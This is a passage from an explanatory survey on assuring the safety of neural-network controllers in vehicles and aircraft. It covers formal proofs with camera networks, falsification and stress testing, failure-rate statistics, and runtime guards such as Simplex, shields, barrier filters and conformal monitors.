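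All these proofs are about a set of equations, and a small change to the equations can change the result. Three tools proved that the single pendulum's controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the controller does not meet the requirement.

### A braking system with a camera

Every controller in the competition receives the state as numbers. A braking system with a camera receives an image, and no equation gives the image from the state. The same car 20 metres ahead produces different pixels in rain, at dusk or with a new coat of paint. The second step of the procedure needs the set of all images that the camera could deliver at that distance, and nobody can write that set down. (Geometric models of a camera exist, but only for simple scenes.)

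Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. This image generator is trained on example images to produce what the camera would show at a given distance. Its four other inputs represent everything else that affects the image. Because the generator is an ordinary network, a verifier can analyze the whole chain from distance to image to braking force to new distance.

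The car in their study approaches a stationary vehicle. They divided all distances up to 60 metres and all speeds up to 30 metres a second into 10,000 cells, and ran 5,000 simulations in each cell to look for collisions. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the cells with no collisions were safe. At first they could not prove any of them safe, even for a car 60 metres away and barely moving. Such a car covers at most 1.5 centimetres in a control period of 0.05 seconds. But if any part of the computed set crossed into the next cell, the method counted that whole cell as reachable, and after enough repetitions the reachable cells extended to the stationary vehicle.

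Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining up to three control periods into one large network and rounding to whole cells less often. They also tried letting the controller act less often:

| Controller | Cells with a collision in simulation | Cells proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 times a second | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 times a second | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
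| Convolutional, 5 times a second | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 times a second | 3,517 | 5,707 | 776 |

The slower controllers brake slightly worse but are much easier to verify, which gives designers an incentive to accept worse braking. The computing time was also considerable, at about 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional network at ten actions a second and about 3,600 for the transformer, the type of network that language models use. Both networks worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

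This is a closed-loop proof for a system that contains a camera network, but its assumptions are strong. The obstacle doesn't move, and the brakes exactly follow a simple linear equation, which rules out wet roads. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. The proof also leaves out most of what the generator can draw, and in effect covers a single appearance of the road with tiny variations. Training drew the four extra numbers from the standard bell curve, where about two thirds of values lie between −1 and 1, but the proof allows only values between −0.01 and 0.01. In a billion random draws of the four numbers, all four would fall in that range about four times.

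### Assuming a limit on the camera's error

Another approach leaves out the image. Engineers assume that the camera and its network report the true state with an error below some limit, and they prove the system safe for every error within that limit. One experiment in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) allows errors of half a metre in each direction and about 6 degrees in heading. The method works backwards from unsafe states on a fixed grid. It has no set to carry forward, so it avoids the compounding error, but the grid grows very quickly as more numbers are needed to describe the state. With 100 points for each number, a braking car needs 10,000 points and a quadrotor needs 10²⁴.

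This leaves the limit itself unproved. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives limits from data by conformal prediction, a statistical method. In its basic form, the method can take the 95th smallest of 99 recorded errors as the limit. The next error will stay within that limit with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided it arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones. For a camera that takes 20 images a second, that allows about one violation a second. A limit that fails at most once in a billion images would need roughly a billion recordings, and a change in the weather could invalidate it.

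Perception contracts make the assumption explicit. They follow an older practice in software called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system has a guarantee that holds only if the other parts meet theirs. The contract gives, for each true state, the set of estimates that the camera network may return, at least in some part of its environment. Control engineers then prove that the machine stays safe if the network's estimates fall within those sets. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies this method to automatic landing and notes that earlier applications had mostly concerned a single vehicle following a lane.

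The proof on the control side can be fully rigorous. On the camera side, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses data as evidence that the real network satisfies its contract, because the network and its dependence on the environment are too complex for proof. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a check where the machine will operate, with a separate statistical guarantee.

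Contracts still make the problem much smaller. Nobody can prove that a network recognises cars, but engineers can measure how often its distance estimate is off by more than half a metre on dry roads in daylight. If the proof assumes that the error is never larger than that, they know which error to look for when they test the car.

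## The view that the whole machine should be tested

Test engineers care about what the finished machine does, and none of the proofs so far covered a finished machine. The proof for the camera-based brake, for instance, covered a simplified car that receives generated images. A car on a test track has its real camera, brakes and software, including the software's delays, and any faults that the engineers did not think to put into the equations.

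Accidents often arise from interactions between components. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a "system failure" when every component meets its requirements but the combination still does harm. They think such failures at least partly explain the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 crashes linked to MCAS software. Testing the whole machine might reveal a fault of this kind, which a proof about one component would not.

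Testing is also a black-box method, meaning it uses only the system's inputs and outputs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives this as the reason such methods generally scale to large and complex systems.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks for such methods: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

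### Searching for a failure

Random tests of a fairly good system nearly always pass, and a pass alone doesn't help the tester choose what to try next. Falsification is a directed search, usually in simulation, for an input that makes the system break its specification. To direct the search, the tester needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing.

Signal temporal logic supplies one. It is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. In this language, "the distance is always at least 5 metres" becomes

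G (distance ≥ 5)

where G stands for "globally", or at every moment of the run. A few rules turn any such statement into a number:

- At a single moment, "distance ≥ 5" scores the distance minus 5.
- "Always" takes the lowest score of the run, and "at some point" takes the highest.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

A run's score for this rule is therefore its smallest distance minus 5. If the car's smallest distance from the obstacle is 12 metres in one run and 7 metres in another, the scores are 7 and 2. Both runs pass, but an optimiser will try new inputs near those of the second. If one of these brings the smallest distance down to 4.2 metres, the score is −0.8 and the search has found a failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms and reinforcement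 learning among the optimisers in use. None of them can show that a system is safe, because a search that finds no failures may have missed the inputs that cause them.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applied the method to a simulated emergency brake. The brake uses radar to measure distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that a neural network detects obstacles in camera images. Each image contains 1.8 million numbers, far too many for an optimiser to vary one by one. The researchers therefore first simulated the brake with a network that was always right, then with one that was always wrong. The network's answer could matter only for starting speeds and distances at which the brake stopped in time with the first network but not with the second. For those cases, they generated images of a car on a desert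 road, varying only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness.

They found that AlexNet, a well-known image network, tended to miss a car in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. When the obstacle was there, a simulated car starting 45 metres away at 27 miles an hour scored −23.9 on a rule that required only that it not collide. The score is a distance, which can presumably become that negative because the simulated car drives on through the obstacle. When they moved the obstacle into a lane, the score rose to 9.1. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the brake relies on radar at that range. Testing the networks alone would not have distinguished the harmless error from the dangerous one.

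### From simulation to the test track

An optimiser can vary only what somebody has described, so testers need a way to write down traffic situations. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) names four levels of scenario, the most specific of which is the concrete scenario. In Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, a tester describes the road, the vehicles and the people, and gives a probability distribution for anything that may vary. The tester can then generate any number of concrete tests by sampling from the program.

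Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic to find out whether failures in simulation also happen on a track. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. It broke this rule in about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests. The Scenic program made every value in each range equally likely, so this figure does not estimate how often the car would fail in traffic.

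They then chose seven of the tests and ran them with a real car, running the open-source driving software Apollo, and a dummy pedestrian on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but near unsafe tests | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

The sample is small, but if the simulation had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Simulation also saved a lot of work. About eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for some 25 runs, so running all 1,294 tests there would have been impractical.

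The recordings suggested that the car had failed for several reasons. In the collision, its perception software lost the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. In the other four, the planning software kept switching between yielding and going first, which even a perfect camera network would not have prevented.

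However, the simulation was not accurate enough to replace the track. In one test the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away and the real one came within 1.94. Repeated track runs of another test gave smallest distances from 3 to 14 metres. Fremont and colleagues measured worst-case differences between real and simulated journeys of roughly 5 to 11 (in metres or seconds), and concluded that they could not derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone. (Language models can now help to write scenarios: Zheng and colleagues used one to turn a Texas traffic handbook into tests that exposed faults in three driving systems.)

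### The most likely failure

Falsification can return a failure that requires a very improbable series of events. Engineers would rather fix failures that are likely to happen, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) treats the search as a game against the system. At each step, a program chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pilot's slow response, and reinforcement learning trains it to choose those that earn the most points.

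At every step, the program receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is a small penalty for a common event and a large one for a rare event. It receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise loses points according to how far the system was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most probable one scores highest. Suppose two aircraft collide either when a pilot reacts late and an instrument misreads, each with a probability of one in ten, or when the intruder dives suddenly, with a probability of one in a thousand. The first path has a probability of one in a hundred, so the search should favor it.

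The system tested was a prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The testers had only the compiled software and could not see its internal state. Their program controlled the encounter by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, and it could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails, which helps check whether an update has introduced a new fault.

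Such searches tend to keep finding the same failure and miss others. They also do not give engineers a failure rate, which a safety target requires.

### Making rare events common

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count crashes, but when crashes are rare, nearly all the computing time goes to uneventful journeys. Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate to account for this.

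Suppose the car ahead brakes hard on one journey in 10,000, and the car under test can crash only when that happens. A tester simulates 1,000 journeys with hard braking on half of them, and 50 journeys end in a crash. Hard braking was 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one crash in 100,000 journeys. With ordinary sampling, the tester would have needed about 100,000 simulations to expect one crash.

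That example favors the method because the tester knew in advance what causes crashes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) had to let the method learn which conditions were dangerous. They tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks, in a highway scenario and needed between 2 and 20 times less effort than ordinary random sampling.

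The result also depends on the traffic model. If drivers really brake hard on one journey in 1,000, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not correct the estimate.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of conventional software measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, which gives them a rough way to tell when they have tested too little. This measure is useless for a neural network because almost any input runs every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test.

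This measure at least distinguished between sets of tests. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network, 76.4 per cent in another and 83.6 per cent in a third. *DeepXplore* also came with a program that generated new tests. Given several networks trained for the same task, it looked for inputs that raised coverage and made the networks disagree. If two networks disagree about a picture, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the picture.

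In the two-neuron network from the worked example, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives both neurons a total of 1. With a threshold of zero, this single test reaches 100 per cent coverage without showing whether the output can exceed 2.5 for other inputs. Researchers responded to this weakness with finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. But this measure still treats each neuron separately, and a failure may depend on a particular combination of neuron values.

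The evidence has weakened the case for coverage measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares several of them with how well networks withstand small changes to their inputs. Zheng, Ruchkin and their co-authors also cite work showing that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily reveal more faults. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports that participants at an expert meeting in March 2026 agreed that such measures are "too weak and poorly grounded" for meaningful safety arguments.

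No single measure has replaced it. Surprise adequacy rates a test by how much it differs from the training examples, which at least directs testers towards unfamiliar cases. The 2026 meeting preferred to count situations in the world. For a braking system, three kinds of road user, two directions of approach, and day or night give twelve combinations, and a tester can see which ones the tests have missed. This makes more sense as evidence about a car, but it is still a research proposal, and somebody has to work out which situations to list.

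### Three divided by n

To estimate a failure rate, testers need to draw tests at random from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of situations the system will meet in use. Even a good list of situations is not enough. With random tests, they can calculate how strongly a run without failures supports the claim that the failure rate is low.

Let p be the probability of failure in one test. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). Now ask how large p could be before a clean record would become too lucky to believe, say with a chance below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, so

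p = 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails no more than once in 1,000. The same rule works for hours or miles:

| Claim at 95 per cent confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| No more than one failure in 1,000 tests | 3,000 tests |
| No more deaths per mile than human drivers cause (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
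| One hundredth of that death rate | 27.5 billion miles |
| No more than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The 275 million miles come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for only a billion hours in the last case because they use a weaker standard, under which a system that has run for n hours without a failure has, with no other information, about an even chance of running for another n hours without one. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies tested at once.

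Butler and Finelli had reached the same conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that running several independently written versions of a program does not avoid the problem, because testing cannot show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

One failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs a little under 60 per cent more tests to reach the same limit. But engineers will want to fix the fault, and the repaired system is a new system, so the count of tests starts again at zero.

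Runs from a search that finds no failure do not count towards n either. A falsifier deliberately picks unusual tests, so 10,000 runs without a failure do not support a failure rate of 3/10,000. Simulated hours drawn from a realistic profile do count, and computers can produce them in large numbers, but the resulting rate applies to the simulator. A simulator can differ greatly from reality, as it did in the test where the simulated pedestrian had nearly 6 metres to spare and the real dummy had less than 2.

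### Driverless cars on public roads

Testing in real traffic avoids the problems of simulation, and Waymo has a long record of driving in it with its driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January of that year, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. By September 2025 Waymo put its total at 127 million miles.

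This is good evidence about injuries, which are common enough for tens of millions of miles to reveal a difference. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 127 million miles, the 3/n rule would exclude only a death rate more than about twice that of human drivers. A growing fleet can pass 275 million miles, but a clean record of that length would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Showing that they meet the targets Bloomfield and Rushby consider plausible, 100 to 1,000 times better than people, would take 27.5 to 275 billion miles.

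The injury comparison also has weaknesses. It depends on the estimate for human drivers, who do not report every crash and who drive on roads and in weather that a taxi company can avoid. The software also changed during those miles, so the record covers several versions of the system. These weaknesses seem unlikely to account for the whole 85 per cent difference, but they limit how far the result applies to a new city or a new version.

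Some dangerous situations are also too rare to appear in a record beforehand. In San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response probably contributed to the decision.

### Confidence from before the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the tester knows nothing about the system except its test results. An aircraft engineer who has traced every line of code to a requirement knows much more. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results.

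Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults. If they are wrong, they don't know how often it will fail, so the method assumes the failure rate that gives the worst prediction. This is an intermediate rate, because a system that failed often would probably have failed during the test, and one that hardly ever fails would probably survive the next period too. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, with this prior confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. Without the prior confidence, the chance of another n hours without a failure is about even.

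The tenfold gain depends mostly on the engineers' earlier work, and testing adds a modest amount. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the worst case is a faulty system that fails about once in 4n hours. The chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is then 3.6 per cent, so the probability of no failure is at least 96 per cent. Before the test, that probability was already at least 95 per cent, because the engineers were 95 per cent sure that there were no faults. If they had been only 50 per cent sure, the same test would guarantee a probability of only about 60 per cent.

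Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with a method called bootstrapping. A fleet may need a billion safe hours over its life, but in the first year, with few machines in service, 100,000 may be enough. The tenfold gain reduces the test to 10,000 hours, which ten machines can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a claim about the next million, and so on as the fleet grows.

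Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping that starts from tests and experience alone, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. He points out that even then, the first users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage. They add that in commercial aviation every incident is investigated and airlines must correct the faults found. They cite a statistical model in which such repairs make a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some are imperfect.

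The calculation also requires the future to resemble the past, so engineers have to show that new software, new security threats, a changing environment or data building up in memory will not alter the failure rate. This requirement is hard to meet for a car that regularly receives software updates.

For learned components, though, the larger obstacle is justifying the 95 per cent prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby base it on a thorough understanding of the design, which they consider currently infeasible for neural networks. A proof about a network can supply part of that understanding, but only for the property and inputs it covers. Without the prior confidence, a tester can claim only the 3/n bound.

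## The view that the network should be guarded rather than trusted

If nobody can justify 95 per cent confidence in a neural network, engineers can design the machine so that its safety does not depend on the network. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. Its supporters expect the learned component to fail occasionally, so they surround it with guards, which are simpler components that engineers can specify, read and check in the traditional way. Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective instead try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis.

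Most real designs lie between the two, depending on how much their safety argument relies on the network working correctly. At the dependability end, it doesn't rely on this at all, so the argument has to hold even if the network outputs nonsense. Engineers already had similar methods for ordinary software, which they used when they had to put a bought-in program of uncertain origin into a critical system.

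The argument for guards is that they are simple enough to check. A guard that compares the distance to an obstacle with the car's stopping distance takes a few lines of code, and engineers may be able to prove all of it correct. They could then be confident in the guard before it is used, which they can't be with the network.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running. Simplex has three parts:

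- The advanced controller performs well but comes with no guarantee. In a learning-enabled system, this is the part that contains the network.
- The trusted controller does less, but engineers can verify it. In a car it might only brake, and in a drone it might only hover.
- The runtime monitor checks the state of the machine and applies a switching rule, which decides which controller is in charge.

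The general name for such arrangements is runtime assurance. Zheng and colleagues describe it as separating capability from authority, because the network can output any command but the monitor determines whether it takes effect.

The switching rule must hand over control while the trusted controller still has room to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres between checks. A monitor that finds the obstacle 41 metres away can't wait, because at the next check it will be only 39 metres away. The guard therefore has to brake at any check where the distance is 42 metres or less. In general, with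 speed v, deceleration a and time T between checks, the rule is

brake if distance ≤ v²/(2a) + v × T.

The proof is short and doesn't involve the network. If the distance is more than 42 metres at one check, it is more than 40 metres at the next, and the car can still stop.

This guard is easy to verify, but validating it requires checking its assumptions against the car's behaviour and the road conditions. The rule assumes that the car keeps a constant speed between checks. If the network could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the guard would need 43.2 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 82 metres.

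Many machines have no such simple formula. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. For an explicit monitor, engineers compute the set of safe states in advance. An implicit monitor simulates the trusted controller from the current state while the machine is running. On a bend, for instance, it could simulate an emergency stop at every check and switch to the trusted controller as soon as the simulated car came too close to something. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) notes that computing reachable states on board takes a lot of processing, and that a switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the trusted controller can recover. If their description is too cautious, the trusted controller will often take over unnecessarily.

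Bloomfield and Rushby report that F3269-17, a guideline for unmanned aircraft from the standards body ASTM, endorses guarding complex components with conventionally engineered ones. *GURU* (2026) cites work that applies runtime assurance to aircraft flight control and to spacecraft. In a simple case, an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a block of airspace called a geofence. A conventional navigation system establishes where the aircraft is, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft reaches the boundary. The claim that the aircraft stays inside is then as strong as the evidence for those two systems, however badly the AI on board behaves.

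### Correcting commands instead of taking over

A Simplex switch removes the network from control completely. Other guards leave it in control and change only the commands that would be unsafe.

A shield does this when the network chooses from a list of actions. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres a second, 16 metres from an obstacle. Every second the network can accelerate by 5 metres a second, hold its speed or brake by the same amount, and the car then travels at the new speed for one second. If it accelerates, it will be 1 metre from the obstacle at 15 metres a second and can't avoid a crash. If it holds its speed, it will be 6 metres away and can still stop by braking twice. The shield therefore forbids accelerating and lets the network choose between the other two actions. A second later, if the car has held its speed, the shield permits only braking.

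*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed how to generate shields automatically from a specification written in temporal logic. A shield uses only the inputs and outputs of the learned component, so the same shield can be used with a small network or a language model. Its main drawback is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The paper argues that this is unavoidable, because without such a model there is no way to know which actions to forbid.

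Barrier filters handle commands that vary continuously, such as how hard to brake. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For the braking car, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle. The filter then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains the inequality informally: the safety margin may not shrink faster than an exponential curve. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres a second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 2. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.

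Many commands may satisfy the inequality. The standard filter, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets it out, picks the one closest to what the main controller asked for. For the car at 20 metres a second, with α equal to 1, the inequality works out as a limit on acceleration of h/4 − 5:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
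| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter makes the car hold its speed instead. The Simplex guard would not intervene until 42 metres, and would then brake at full force.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the filter's calculation may have no solution when safety requirements conflict with the machine's limits. At 44 metres, for example, the braking filter requires at least 4 m/s² of braking. If another rule limits braking to 3 m/s² to protect the car behind, no command satisfies both. Filters can also chatter, switching their corrections rapidly back and forth. The inequality applies to continuous time, so a filter that runs every 0.1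 seconds needs extra margin, as the Simplex guard did.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors are designed to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft was within the operational design domain by comparing its position and angles with the permitted approach. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected the image as unfamiliar if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The third rejected an image if the network's internal values just before the output fell outside the ranges typical of correct detections.

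The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. By a strict standard for locating the runway, the network got 20 per cent of them wrong. The figures below follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% | 22% |
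| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Inside the network | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

If images had been rejected at random, 20 per cent of the rejections would have been real errors, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance on these images. This is a slightly unfair test of the domain monitor, which is designed to enforce the operating conditions rather than predict errors. The monitor inside the network did nearly twice as well as chance but missed four out of five errors.

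The unfamiliar-image monitor was more useful when the researchers degraded the images. With medium random noise, the network failed on 60 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected every image. But with medium frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39 per cent, and the monitor caught only about one error in six. Familiarity is an unreliable guide to correctness because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

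### Setting the threshold

A monitor of this kind needs a threshold for how strange an input must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction, the statistical method control engineers use to bound a camera's error, can set this threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies it to robots, with a threshold that changes during a run.

In a simpler version, engineers record the highest warning score in each of 99 successful runs and take the 95th smallest as the threshold, just as they did with the camera's errors. The score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between and after the recorded scores. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. In general, with n recorded runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α (unrelated to the α of the barrier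 filter), the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Engineers can calculate it without knowing anything about the network or how the scores are distributed.

The guarantee requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A new task or a change in the weather breaks this assumption, so the guarantee can fail in unfamiliar conditions, where engineers need the monitor most. Researchers nevertheless test such monitors on tasks that were missing from the recorded runs.

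The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit the number of missed failures in the same way, engineers would need a good sample of failures, which a fairly safe machine seldom provides. Similarly, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some conformal guarantees for object detection apply only to objects the network has found, so they do not cover a pedestrian it missed. Other methods include missed objects in the guarantee but do not limit the number of false detections.

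(Flight testing may be a more forgiving use, since a trained pilot can judge each warning. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a proof of concept that warns test pilots in advance.)

### A thousand false alarms for every true one

Even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose one camera frame in 100,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of hazardous frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 frames, it will raise about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. At 20 frames a second, a false alarm will occur about every five seconds, and a car that braked hard each time would be unusable. For true alarms to be as common as false ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

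One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, only one in a million sets of three frames would produce a false alarm. But glare that confuses the monitor in one frame will probably still be there in the next, so the improvement is likely to be much smaller. Waiting for two more frames also takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres. A milder response, such as slowing down a little, makes false alarms easier to tolerate but protects less when the alarm is real.

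The 42-metre rule largely avoids this problem because it responds to a measured distance rather than to a suspicion that the network is wrong, but it still requires a way to measure that distance.

### The guard's own perception

Bloomfield and Rushby raise the main objection to guards. A guard checks the machine's actions against a description of its surroundings, and the check is worthless if that description is wrong. If the guard relies on the main network to find obstacles and that network misses a pedestrian, the guard will not brake either. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposed set of rules for checking a self-driving car's actions, has this weakness when it uses the same description as the main system. Giving the guard its own network doesn't solve the problem, because engineers then have to justify trust in that network too. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded"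 only if its guard uses no learning for perception or action.

Engineers can sometimes restrict the machine's job so that the guard has less to detect. A shuttle bus on its own closed track does not have to recognise pedestrians, and a robot in a "virtual cage" only needs a guard that tracks the robot's position. Such restrictions work well, but they exclude the city streets where most people would want a self-driving car.

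Another reply is to use sensors that conventional software can interpret. Bansal and colleagues use lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and a geometric algorithm that groups the reflections into obstacles without identifying what they are. Earlier work had derived conditions under which this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle. At distance x, the obstacle must be at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The range of guaranteed detection limits the car's speed. In the braking example, a guard certain to detect obstacles only within 30 metres could protect a car travelling at up to 16.8 metres a second, or about 60 kilometres an hour.

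To test the guard in simulation, Bansal and colleagues recorded a driving network's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with a parked obstacle in the lane. The car collided in all ten runs without the guard and stopped in time in all ten with it. But when they moved the obstacle to the next lane, the guard stopped the car needlessly in nine runs out of ten because it had no information about lanes. After they let the guard use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car completed seven runs out of ten.

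They prove that this change preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as the lane estimate is right. If the network gets the lane wrong and also misses the obstacle, the guard may now fail too. A double failure seems plausible because both outputs came from a single driving network. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

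Automatic emergency braking is already in use as a simple guard, and some self-driving cars have a version of it. But it deals mainly with forward collisions, while a US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. It can also interfere with good driving. If the main system plans a safe manoeuvre that would set off the emergency brake, it has to choose a worse one. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this creates a dilemma, because guards without learning may be assurable but intervene crudely, while guards with learned perception may intervene more acceptably but nobody can assure them.

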